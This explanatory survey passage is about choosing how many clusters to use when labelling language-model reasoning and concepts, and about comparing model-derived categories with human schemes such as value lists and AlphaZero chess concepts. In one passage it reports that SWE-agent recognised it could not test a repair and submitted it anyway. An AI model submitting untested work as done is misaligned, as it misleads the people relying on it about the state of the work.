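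In *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, Miller and Alexander (2025) studied what makes labels easy to confuse. They clustered Twitter bios and had Google's Gemini Pro name the clusters. They then gave Gemini one bio at a time and asked it to pick the matching name from the full list. Gemini's success depended on how much closer the bio was to the right name than to the nearest wrong one, as measured by embeddings. A longer list usually contains a closer wrong name, so accuracy fell steadily as the number of clusters rose from 2 to 50.

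### Silhouette score

The traditional way to choose the number of clusters is to look for the number that separates the items best. The usual measure is the silhouette score. For each item, let a be its average distance from the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's score is

s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If sentence 6 were on average 0.45 from the other checks and 0.50 from the calculations, it would score 0.10, almost on the border between the two. A typical calculation with distances of 0.10 and 0.90 would score 0.89. Researchers average the scores over all items, repeat this for each number of clusters, and favour the number with the highest average.

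The silhouette score depends only on distances, so it doesn't measure whether the clusters have sensible names. If an embedding separates sentences by subject, clusters such as "trains", "tanks" and "triangles" would score highly, even if the researcher wanted to know what each sentence does.

Clusters can also be useful despite a low silhouette score. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini list the skills that each of 9,523 test questions requires. The paper then clustered the 13,276 different descriptions and used the clusters to predict which questions each of 3,811 language models would answer correctly. Agglomerative clustering gave the best predictions at every cluster count tried, but its silhouette score with 50 clusters was only 0.053, compared with 0.144 for k-means.

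Venhoff and colleagues had a similar problem with cosine similarity, another geometric measure. It measures how closely two lists of numbers, or vectors, point in the same direction, and is 1 when the directions are identical. The similarity between the vectors for their reasoning categories was close to 1 for nearly every taxonomy they tried, so it could not help them choose one. They asked a judge to compare the written descriptions instead.

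### Feature splitting and feature absorption

With more groups, a taxonomy may divide a concept in ways that people would not. A similar effect in sparse autoencoders is called feature splitting, where one feature in a small autoencoder corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one. For example, a "checking" feature might split into "checking arithmetic" and "checking units". This is often harmless, because the narrower features can also be recognisable concepts.

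Feature absorption causes more trouble for labels. It happens when a broad feature is inactive on some items it should cover because a narrower feature is active on them instead. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for checking and another for substituting a solution back into an equation. Sentence 6 ("Putting x = 7 back into the equation gives 28, as it should") belongs to both. But the autoencoder can use only a few features for each sentence, so it can use one fewer by building the "checking" part into the substitution feature. The checking feature is then inactive on sentence 6.

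Feature 13143 in the study by Kim and colleagues seemed to respond to every word beginning with "sta" except "state", which may be an example of absorption. The expert classed it as incoherent splitting, a category that would include most cases of absorption because the boundary between the two features looks arbitrary.

Absorption lowers a good label's score. A judge who reads "Checking an earlier result" will accept sentence 6, and the test will count this as a mistake because the feature was inactive on that sentence. The label "Checking an earlier result, except by substitution" would score better, but mathematics teachers don't use that concept. K-means can produce the same exceptions because it assigns each item to only one cluster. If a narrow cluster forms among the items of a broad one, the broad cluster loses those items.

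Larger autoencoders also tend to be less repeatable. Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-feature autoencoder five times, from different random starting points, and paired the features from different runs. On average, 93% of the features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They cite a rate of about 30% from earlier work on large autoencoders. This suggests that a short list of reasoning categories is fairly stable, but the 0.7 threshold may have been too low. If the vectors for different categories in these autoencoders had cosine similarities close to 1, as in the taxonomies above, two features with unrelated meanings could count as a match.

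### Accuracy and information

Accuracy alone always favours fewer groups. With only one group, "Sentence", every label would be correct but uninformative. A fairer comparison also measures how much information a label gives about which cluster an item came from.

The unit for this is the bit, the amount one learns from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If there are k clusters of equal size, knowing an item's cluster for certain is worth log2(k) bits, so eight clusters are worth 3 bits. A judge who is sometimes wrong provides less. If the judge picks the right label with probability p and spreads the mistakes evenly over the other labels, the information is

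I = log2(k) − H(p) − (1 − p) × log2(k − 1)

where H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p). H(p) is the uncertainty about whether the judge's choice is right. The last term is the further uncertainty about which of the other k − 1 clusters is the true one when the choice is wrong.

In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) sorted text into 64 clusters to find out which subjects were missing from collections of recorded speech. The texts were web pages and transcripts, not a model's own outputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read examples from the middle of each cluster and some from neighbouring clusters, then wrote a title, a description and rules for what belonged in the cluster. The researchers then gave it held-out texts and asked it to choose one of the 64 labels for each. It chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

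If the 64 clusters were equally common in the test, and the mistakes were evenly spread, the information would be 6 − 0.99 − 0.44 × 5.98, or about 2.4 bits. The table compares this with two invented taxonomies:

| Clusters | Accuracy | Information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (invented) | 95% | 1.9 bits | 83% |
| 10 (invented) | 85% | 2.2 bits | 67% |
| 64 (text domains) | 56% | 2.4 bits | 40% |

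The 64 labels carry the most information, even though they are wrong almost half the time. They would need an accuracy of only about 49% to carry as much as the five-cluster taxonomy. However, they capture a much smaller share of the information a perfect judge could provide, so the choice of taxonomy depends on whether one cares about the total or the share.

Mistakes are rarely spread evenly across clusters. A judge is more likely to confuse "algebra" with "geometry" than with "gardening", and a mistake between similar clusters still indicates roughly where an item belongs. If all the mistakes were split evenly among three neighbours of the true cluster, the 64 labels would carry about 4.3 bits. The formula gives the minimum information for equal clusters at a given accuracy, and the true amount can be much higher.

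Merging labels that a judge has already assigned can raise accuracy and never lowers it, but it cannot add information. Suppose the 64 clusters form eight broad groups of eight, and three quarters of the judge's mistakes stay within the right group. Merging each group into one label removes those mistakes, and accuracy rises from 56% to 89%. But the information falls from about 3.1 bits to 2.2, because the reader no longer learns which of the eight clusters in a group was most likely.

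Neither number measures whether the clusters are worth knowing about. A label such as "Sentences with an even number of words" could be perfectly accurate and provide a full bit of information without describing anything a reader cares about.

### A search in which the score kept rising

Venhoff and colleagues made the most systematic search for the right number of reasoning categories. They tried 5 to 50 clusters at six layers of each of nine models and compared the resulting taxonomies by averaging the judge's scores for consistency (F1), completeness and independence.

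The combined score rose with the number of clusters. Overall, the gains became smaller after 10 to 20 clusters, though for some models this happened earlier. The researchers chose taxonomies of 5 to 15 categories, although larger ones generally scored higher. The design of the measures helps explain why the score did not eventually fall, even though more categories may be easier to confuse.

The F1 score is based on yes/no questions about one category at a time, so it can easily miss overlap between labels. Suppose a clustering method splits five broad groups into ten narrow ones each, making 50 clusters of equal size, and the judge always recognises the broad group but can't tell the narrow ones within it apart. For any given label, the judge will accept every member, along with every sentence from the nine other clusters in the same broad group. Those nine clusters make up only 9 in 49,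 or 18%, of the non-members, so in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the judge's F1 score would be 0.92. If it had to pick one label from all 50, it would be right 10% of the time.

The completeness score has a similar weakness, because the judge doesn't see the other categories. A narrower description can fit its sentences more closely, so the score may rise even when three other categories would fit just as well.

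Independence is the share of category pairs that the judge considers distinct, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of categories. If every category had exactly one indistinguishable twin, 5 of the 45 pairs among 10 categories would be too similar, and independence would be 89%. With 50 categories, 25 of the 1,225 pairs would be too similar, and independence would be 98%. The score would rise even though each category would be just as confusing to a reader.

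Averaging can then hide a fall in one measure behind rises in the others, and the researchers also rescaled each measure within each model:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

This changes how much each measure counts, but not whether it rises or falls. If independence varied only from 0.90 to 0.98 and the F1 score from 0.60 to 0.90, a gain of 0.04 in independence would count as much as a gain of 0.15 in F1.

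Rescaling also makes it impossible to compare models, because every model's best score becomes 1, whatever it was originally. Venhoff and colleagues nevertheless cite the rescaled results as evidence that their taxonomies are of similar quality for models trained in different ways, a claim that only the original scores could support.

The bend is still a reasonable place to stop if the goal is a short list that accounts for most of the improvement. But the search doesn't show that the models have 10 to 20 kinds of reasoning step, or that a person could tell 15 categories apart more easily than 30. Asking a judge to choose among all the labels at each cluster count would have tested that directly.

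### A "Goldilocks zone" of 16 to 22 clusters

Miller and Alexander had a model choose among all the labels. They took the idea of a "Goldilocks zone", with neither too few groups nor too many, from research on how languages divide up colours. Having more colour words makes a language more precise but harder to learn.

Their data were seven collections of 21,599 to 41,927 Twitter descriptions each, from people who had posted about American politics. They clustered every collection into each number of groups from 2 to 50, which produced 343 taxonomies, and had Gemini assign 1,000 descriptions to groups in each one. Besides accuracy, they measured adjusted mutual information, which compares the true groups with Gemini's choices. This measure is similar to the share of the maximum in the table above, but it corrects for chance. It peaked at about 20 groups and then slowly declined.

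This measure can fall beyond 20 clusters even if the labels carry no fewer bits. In the table above, the total rises from 1.9 bits to 2.4 while the share of the maximum falls from 83% to 40%. The researchers also formed comparison groups by assigning descriptions at random. With many clusters, these random groups had about as much adjusted mutual information as the real ones, or more. This result is puzzling, and Miller and Alexander suggest that a few extreme results may have raised the average.

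The proposed range of 16 to 22 clusters comes from comparing two rankings of the 49 cluster counts. Each ranking is based on how far the real clusters beat the random ones on one of the measures, in standard deviations. As the number of clusters increased, one ranking generally rose and the other generally fell, and they crossed several times between 16 and 22.

The crossing point depends partly on the range of cluster counts tested. If one ranking rose steadily and the other fell steadily, they would cross in the middle of the range, at 26 for a search from 2 to 50 and at 51 for a search from 2 to 100. The crossing is much weaker evidence of an ideal number than the steady fall in Gemini's accuracy is of a tradeoff. Even if 20 clusters were ideal for Twitter descriptions, a different number might be ideal for the steps in a mathematical argument.

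### From 14 million tags to 33,000 concepts

Some projects need far more concepts than a person could read through. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model whose predictions pass through a layer of named concepts. This lets users see which concepts contributed to an answer and strengthen or weaken them. The concepts had to cover web pages, computer code, mathematics and academic writing.

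A language model read 44 million short passages and wrote tags for each, producing nearly 14 million different tags. The team grouped the tags by k-means, trying nine values of k, the number of clusters, from 100 to 100,000. Silhouette scores showed broad trends but could not reliably distinguish nearby values of k, so the team also had a language model rate the coherence of tags sampled from each cluster's centre, from its edge and at random. Coherence rose with k and levelled off between about 40,000 and 80,000 clusters. Beyond that, the method took more computation and began to split coherent groups.

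They set k at 80,000, or about 175 tags per cluster, and removed roughly 17,000 clusters that were not coherent enough. After naming the rest, they repeatedly merged concepts whose names and descriptions were nearly the same. The first round reduced the library from about 62,000 concepts to 39,000, and later rounds brought it to just over 33,000.

The team had to merge clusters because measuring coherence doesn't detect duplicates. If a method splits "missing pets" into two clusters, both will be coherent. Because of the merging, the final number of concepts depends less on k than on how similar two concepts had to be before the team merged them. The team chose the similarity thresholds by trial, and a stricter or looser one would have given a different number.

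Madsen and colleagues recognised that a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster and that another model may approve the name, so they tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in its passages compared with all passages. Nine people named these lists without seeing the names the library used, and rated how recognisable a concept the words formed on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the lists they rated, 55% received a 4 or 5, and 17% received a 1 or 2.

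Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The library | 3.98 |
| People in the first part of the test | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification of subjects | 2.08 |

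This is better evidence than an ordinary approval rate, because the raters could have preferred a human name or a wrong one. The library's names may have done better than the human names partly because the labeller had read 50 to 100 tags from each cluster, while the people who wrote the human names had seen only the word list.

The scores raters gave to the names of similar concepts are the most relevant evidence on how the number of groups affects labelling accuracy. On average, raters scored these names well below the right ones, so they could often tell neighbouring concepts apart. But the scores varied widely, and a rater could give high scores to two names at once. The test also covered only about one concept in a thousand, and raters didn't have to pick the right name from a long list of close alternatives.

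Applying the concepts to new text was harder than naming them. A language model rated how relevant concepts were to passages, also from 1 to 5. Concepts that came from a passage's own tags averaged 3.50, while those that a separately trained classifier assigned to new passages averaged 2.94. Some of the drop may be due to the classifier's training data, which had examples of concepts that fitted a passage but no confirmed examples of concepts that didn't.

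### Labels that fit only one item

*Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* by Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), an early study of mathematical skills, shows what happens when the groups are very narrow. GPT-4 named the skill needed for each of 7,500 competition problems and produced about 5,000 names, or one for every 1.5 problems. It labelled a problem about a triangle whose area equals its perimeter "understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation". The name is accurate, but it is closer to a summary of the problem than to a category, and few other problems will fit it.

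GPT-4 then grouped the 5,000 names into 117 broader skills, which put the triangle problem under "understanding_of_triangles". The researchers did the same for a set of primary-school problems, reducing about 500 names to 22. That list still contains both "addition_and_subtraction" and "addition_subtraction", and both "percentage_calculation" and "percentage_calculations". No judge could reliably choose between labels like these, so labelling can be unreliable even with a short list.

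Conversely, a long list of groups can be effectively shorter than it looks. Arda and colleagues grouped their skill descriptions into 100 clusters with an average of about 139 questions each, but 36 of the clusters had fewer than ten questions. Those 36 account for at most about 2% of the assignments, so nearly all the data fall into the other 64. One of the largest clusters, "Truthfulness of Nested Statements", has 1,880 questions.

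Labels are hard to check for clusters that contain few questions. Three engineers reviewed up to ten questions from each cluster, 780 in all, and judged whether each question required the named skill. A majority of the engineers approved 83.6% of the assignments. If each of the 64 larger clusters supplied ten questions, the other 36 supplied only 140, or about four each. The reviewers therefore saw every question in those smaller clusters, but four questions are little evidence that the label would fit new ones.

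If most items fall into a few clusters, knowing an item's cluster gives less than log2(k) bits of information, because a reader could often have guessed it. Splitting the cluster of 1,880 questions could therefore add much more information than splitting a rare cluster, which adds hardly any.

### Agreement at three levels of detail

The clearest evidence of how detail affects agreement comes from Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy of what agents do, presented in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It has 10 actions, such as "reasoning" and "executing", which divide into 46 sub-actions and then into 120 leaf categories. Six of the researchers built it from descriptions of agents in published papers, with suggestions from a language model, so a model didn't find these concepts by itself. But the same passages can be labelled at all three levels, which makes the levels easy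 to compare.

The researchers measured agreement between two people on 90 quotations from agents' records, among three language models on 523 passages, and between a person and each model on 36 quotations. The table gives kappa:

| Level | Categories | Two people | Three models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| Sub-action | 46 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
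| Leaf | 120 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

At the finest level, the two people chose the same category for only 30% of the quotations. The models' agreement fell much less. The models may apply long lists of definitions more consistently than people do, or they may share habits that people don't. The comparison also includes only passages that all three models had picked out, which may have been the clearer ones. Each model matched the person on only about a third of the quotations, so the models' agreement with one another doesn't make their labels at this level a good guide to a person's choice.

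Practice and clearer definitions can improve agreement. Before the taxonomy was final, two of the researchers labelled sentences from research papers and had a kappa of 0.48 for sub-actions. After they discussed unclear definitions for about an hour and a half and revised the rules, their kappa was 0.72 on 20 new sentences. The sample was small and the text was tidier than an agent's records, but the result suggests that unclear definitions cause some of the disagreement at finer levels.

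These figures also show that the information formula can be badly misleading when mistakes aren't evenly spread. The two people agreed on 86% of actions, 48% of sub-actions and 30% of leaf categories. If we treat agreement as accuracy and assume the categories are equal in size, the formula gives 2.3 bits for the information one person's label provides about the other's at the action level, 1.7 at the sub-action level and 1.2 at the leaf level. But a leaf label can't provide less information than an action label, because anyone who knows the leaf category also knows the action it belongs to.

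The formula fails here because people who chose different leaf categories, the finest level, usually disagreed only about details within the same action. They agreed on the action in about 80% of these cases, compared with about 9% if disagreements were spread evenly.

### Letting the use decide

The right number of groups depends on how the labels will be used. Comparing how often two agents do something calls for a small number of reliable labels, because the comparison is meaningful only if people would apply the category in much the same way. For example, Gao and colleagues found that "executing" made up 29.5% of the labelled actions of SWE-agent, which repairs software, and 17.3% of those of HyperAgent, which does similar work. They conclude that their checks support comparisons at the level of the ten actions, and that finer interpretations need more testing.

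Someone looking for an unusual failure needs finer labels. In one record, the leaf categories showed that SWE-agent recognised that it could not test a repair and submitted it anyway. At the action level, this would have been "evaluating" followed by "executing", which also describes much ordinary work. A wrong label does little harm in such a search, because a person can read each case it turns up, but it would do more harm in a claim about frequency. Gao and colleagues found the pattern in 4 of 16 failed attempts and 1 of 16 successful ones, a difference that chance could easily produce even with perfect labels.

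When a program uses the labels, people don't have to remember them, so the number of labels can be chosen by how well the program performs. Didolkar and colleagues gave GPT-4 worked examples that shared a label with the problem it had to solve. It solved 53.9% of the competition problems when the examples matched on one of the 117 skills, and 50.3% when they matched only on a broad topic such as algebra. The finer labels were better for this purpose, whether or not two teachers would have applied them in the same way.

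A program's results may not show which number of groups is best. Arda and colleagues tried 50 to 500 skill clusters and found almost no difference in how well they could predict a model's answers. When they used the clusters to choose the best model for each question, accuracy rose only from 64.0% to 67.6%. They kept 100 clusters because these were easier to interpret and needed a smaller network.

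A report that people will read from start to finish needs a short list. Lee and colleagues, for example, reduced several thousand criteria to six. But researchers can also keep finer levels of labels, have people choose among all the labels at each level, and report each finding at the finest level where people agree well enough to support it.

Researchers can also check whether a finding depends on the number of clusters they chose. If, with 15 clusters, one model appears to check its work more often than another, the difference should also appear with 10 and 20. If it appears only with 15, it may come from where the clustering method happened to draw a boundary.

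## Comparing the model's categories with those people use or could learn

A taxonomy with coherent groups and accurate labels can still divide the material differently than people in the field do. It matches an existing human scheme if it groups roughly the same items together for roughly the same reasons.

A category can be understandable without matching any that people use. Anyone could apply the label "Sentences that contain a number above 100", but it is unlikely to be on any teacher's list of reasoning steps. A category can also match one that experts use and still be unfamiliar to most people. For example, a cluster might contain exactly the moves that chess coaches call prophylactic, meaning moves that hinder the opponent's plan. So anyone who claims a match has to specify which scheme and which experts they mean.

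### Measuring the overlap

Suppose a teacher sorts 36 sentences of mathematical reasoning into four categories. A clustering method separately sorts the same sentences into four clusters, and a model labels them. Each cell in the table counts the sentences that a cluster shares with one of the teacher's categories:

| Model's cluster | Restating | Calculating | Checking | Planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
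| Restating the problem | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Doing arithmetic | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Substituting a solution | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Voicing doubt | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 36 |

Coverage is the share of categories in one scheme that have a counterpart in the other. Suppose a cluster's counterpart is the category that supplies more than half of its members. All four clusters then have a counterpart in the teacher's scheme, so coverage of the clusters is 100%. Coverage of the teacher's scheme is only 75%, because the planning sentences are scattered and that category has no matching cluster. Reporting coverage in only one direction can hide this gap. Adding clusters also tends to raise coverage of the human scheme, since each one is another chance of a match.

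Purity is the share of items that belong to the most common human category in their cluster. Here it is (9 + 9 + 4 + 5) ÷ 36, or 0.75. Its weakness is that 36 clusters of one sentence each would have a perfect purity of 1.

The adjusted Rand index avoids this by looking at pairs of items. There are 630 pairs among 36 sentences. The teacher puts 150 of them in the same category, the clustering method puts 177 in the same cluster, and 95 are together in both. If the groups kept their sizes but their members were random, about 150 × 177 ÷ 630 = 42.1 pairs would be together in both. The index is

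ARI = (observed − expected) ÷ (maximum − expected)

where the maximum is the average of 150 and 177, or 163.5. This gives (95 − 42.1) ÷ (163.5 − 42.1), or about 0.44. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

Some of the disagreement comes from one human category being split into two clusters. Only 16 of the 45 pairs formed by the teacher's ten checks stay together, because most of the checks are divided between "Substituting a solution" and "Voicing doubt". Merging these two clusters raises the index to 0.52 and leaves purity at 0.75. A teacher would probably accept substitution as a kind of checking, so the split is a finer division rather than a mistake. The planning sentences are a more serious problem, because merging clusters cannot produce a category that contains all of them and nothing else.

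### Concepts with written criteria

All these measures need two sortings of the same items. Researchers often have only two lists of category names, and someone has to judge which names mean the same thing. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of comparison for LLooM, a system for finding concepts in text. LLooM was used on writing by people, such as social media posts and summaries of research papers, but the method would work on a model's outputs too.

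In LLooM, a language model reduces each text to a few short points, and the system clusters the points. GPT-4 then looks for patterns that some of the points in a cluster share. For each pattern, it writes a name and a question that decides whether a text belongs. The question for "Devaluation of men" is "Does the text example suggest that men are not valued?" Finally, a model answers each question for every text, so the question defines the concept regardless of the original cluster. People can answer the same questions, and the model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, with a kappa of about 0.64 in both cases.

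The team compared LLooM with BERTopic, a popular program that clusters texts and describes each cluster with keywords:

| Texts | BERTopic topics also found by LLooM | LLooM concepts also found by BERTopic |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about feminism | 4 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Political posts | 7 of 8 | 7 of 14 |
| Research abstracts | 10 of 12 | 10 of 16 |

One member of the team merged overlapping LLooM concepts and then judged the matches. Many of the concepts that only LLooM found, such as "Expressing frustration", describe tone or attitude. But LLooM missed "Patriarchy" and "Economic inequality", which BERTopic found in the first set of posts.

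The team also used texts that people had already sorted by topic, because neither program is a human standard. LLooM recovered 74% of the 28 topics in summaries of US Congress bills. GPT-4 Turbo, which read the summaries directly, recovered 56%, and BERTopic recovered 29%. On Wikipedia articles with 15 topics, LLooM recovered 81%, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo. The team used GPT-3.5 to match the topic names. In a sample of runs, the percentage of topics recovered according to GPT-3.5 differed from a person's figure by an average of seven percentage points.

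Lam and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did better on Wikipedia because its training data included the articles with their topics. Any comparison with a well-known human scheme has this problem, because a model may recall the scheme rather than find it in the data. To rule this out, the team had GPT-4 write new texts about politics on 40 narrow subjects within ten broad ones. LLooM recovered 98% of the broad subjects and 71% of the narrow ones. These tests measure only how many of the known categories a system recovers, so they don't penalize it for proposing extra concepts that no person would use.

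The team also held one-hour sessions with two researchers who had published studies of the political posts and the research abstracts. The first found 18 of LLooM's 20 concepts and 5 of BERTopic's 8 topics helpful. The second found all 16 concepts and 8 of 12 topics helpful. These ratings are weaker evidence than how the researchers used the concepts. Both researchers knew which system they were using, and a written concept is easier to appreciate than a string of keywords.

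The first researcher found a pattern of posts attacking the other party's positions, which the earlier study had missed. The researcher also thought of "social distrust", a concept from political science that LLooM had not proposed. After the researcher wrote a criterion for it, the system found posts that matched, so LLooM's list of concepts had been incomplete.

### Human values and Claude's values

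Psychologists have several standard lists of human values. Shalom Schwartz's has 10 to 19 values, depending on the version, and Milton Rokeach's has 36. Huang and colleagues write that every value on both lists seems to have an equivalent among those Claude expressed. Schwartz's "stimulation", for example, corresponds to several clusters, including "Intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "Playfulness and humor".

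This is full coverage of the human lists, but it was not hard to achieve with 266 clusters, which give about seven candidates for each of Rokeach's values. The matches can also be loose. Schwartz defines stimulation as wanting excitement and novelty in life, but someone who quietly enjoys logic puzzles is intellectually curious without wanting much of either. A stricter test would mix made-up values into Schwartz's list and ask people to find an equivalent for each among the clusters. If they found one for most of the made-up values too, full coverage would mean little.

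Few of the human schemes that Huang and colleagues examined include epistemic or analytical values, such as "logical coherence", but practical and epistemic values together make up more than half of all the values Claude expressed. They attribute this difference to people often using Claude for intellectual work.

### Reasoning steps sorted by hand

People have also built taxonomies of models' reasoning by reading it. In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (Halim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two annotators with more than five years of programming experience read 1,150 records of reasoning, from five models on 230 Python tasks. They wrote short descriptions of what the models did in 725 of the records and grouped these into actions. They then labeled the other 425 separately using those actions, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.71. They added one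 action, "Style Check", that they had not found in the first set. The final taxonomy has 15 actions in four phases.

The table compares this taxonomy with the one that Venhoff and colleagues built from models' internal activity:

| | Built by hand | Found automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Halim and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues |
| Problems | Python programming | Academic questions |
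| Unit | A sentence, paragraph or section | A sentence |
| Categories | 15, in four phases | 5 to 15 for each model |
| Examples | "Knowledge Recall", "Ambiguity Recognition" | "Applying Known Formulas", "Arithmetic Computation" |

"Knowledge Recall" and "Applying Known Formulas" overlap, but recalling how a Python library works involves no formula. Programming problems rarely require long arithmetic, which is probably why the programming taxonomy has no arithmetic category, rather than a flaw in the method.

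A more basic difference is that the annotators could use context. "The function returns a list" might restate the task or settle a design question, depending on what comes before it. Clustering sentences by their text alone would put both uses together, but clustering by the model's internal activity might separate them, because that activity also depends on the earlier text.

A hand-built scheme is not a neutral standard either. Halim and colleagues conclude that the models follow a human-like coding workflow, from gathering requirements to reviewing the result. Experienced programmers are likely to sort what they read into the stages of their own work, so the resemblance may come partly from the annotators. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to have people and a clustering method sort the same sentences, and then count the overlaps as in the toy table. The annotators' kappa of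 0.71 is a useful reference point, because a clustering method is unlikely to match them much better than they matched each other.

### Same boundaries, different centres

Two groupings can have the same members and still differ in which members are typical. In the 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate how good an example of a category various things were. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined three of these studies, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the embeddings of the same words in more than 40 language models. The models didn't write labels, so the comparison tests only the groups.

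They clustered the embeddings by k-means, with as many clusters as there were human categories. At each model's best layer, the adjusted mutual information between clusters and categories averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This is slightly high because they used the human categories to choose the best layer. At the input layer, which needed no such choice, the average was about 0.45. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

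The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. For most models the rank correlation was below 0.2, though BERT's was 0.38. This matters because labellers often see the items closest to a cluster's centre. If people wouldn't find those items the most typical, the label may describe an unusual part of a familiar category.

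The paper also concludes that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. It scores each grouping by

L = log2(N) − (1 ÷ N) × Σ n_c × log2(n_c) + β × spread

where N is the number of items, n_c is the number in cluster c, and β sets the weight of the last term. The other terms give the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. The spread is the average squared distance of items from their cluster's centre. A lower L is better, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

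That result is close to guaranteed, because k-means searches for clusters that make the embedding distances small, while people formed their categories without reference to any embedding. A fairer test would also measure the spread using people's own judgements of similarity, which might show a smaller spread for the human categories.

### What a mismatch can mean

When a model's category has no human counterpart, the category may be wrong, the human scheme may be incomplete, or the two may serve different purposes. Each explanation leads to different expectations:

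| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The model's category is wrong | People can't find intruders in it or learn it from examples, and it disappears when the method runs on new data |
| The human scheme is incomplete | Experts who see examples can sort new ones and agree with each other, and the category predicts something that the old scheme does not |
| The purposes differ | Each scheme works better for its own task, and experts sort the items differently when their task changes |

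The teacher's scheme includes the cluster "Voicing doubt" under checking. Researchers could try to predict which solutions end in a wrong answer, first from how often each of the teacher's categories occurs and then with a separate count for "Voicing doubt" added. If the extra count improves predictions on new problems, the teacher's scheme leaves out a useful distinction. Halim and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test on their own categories and found, for example, that models that wrote unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) were more likely to produce correct code.

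A cluster might be predictive only because it tracks how long a solution is, so people also have to be able to recognise the category. One category that LLooM found, attacks on the other party's positions, comes close to meeting both conditions. An expert recognised the pattern at once, and it was common in posts that people had rated as hostile. But the expert found it in the same 405 posts LLooM had derived it from, so new posts would be a better test.

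A difference in purpose seems the most likely explanation for the gap in epistemic values. Schwartz and Rokeach wanted to know what guides people's lives, not what makes a good answer to a question. The users in the same conversations also tended to express values about the quality of work, and their ten most common values include efficiency, clarity, accuracy and precision. However, a model extracted both lists, so its habits could have shaped both. Applying the same method to transcripts of human tutors or librarians would help test the explanation. If epistemic values were just as common there, the gap would come from the kind of work rather than from anything special about Claude.

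### Concepts that have no name

If a human scheme is incomplete, there may be no word for what is missing. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should then invent one. Its premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", whose activity followed how positive or negative a text was. The familiar name suggests that the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment. A new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, would remind readers that the machine's concept may differ from the human one in ways nobody has yet found.

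Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in ordinary words may exist for any concept, but they argue that it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. Without the word "house", there would be no "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's title. A new word also means nothing to readers who haven't learned the concept, and if no short description is adequate, they have to learn it from examples.

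### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have.

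They represented each concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible sequences of moves. The researchers looked for the v with the smallest total size (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the sequence AlphaZero preferred and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. The direction then stands for something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

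To find which of these directions were worth teaching, the team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether this helped it on new positions of the same kind more than training on random positions did. This step removed 97.6% of the directions. The team then dropped 27.1% of the rest because activity patterns from human games could reconstruct them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could.

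Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
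| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four improved, and the total rose from 25% to 46%. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time.

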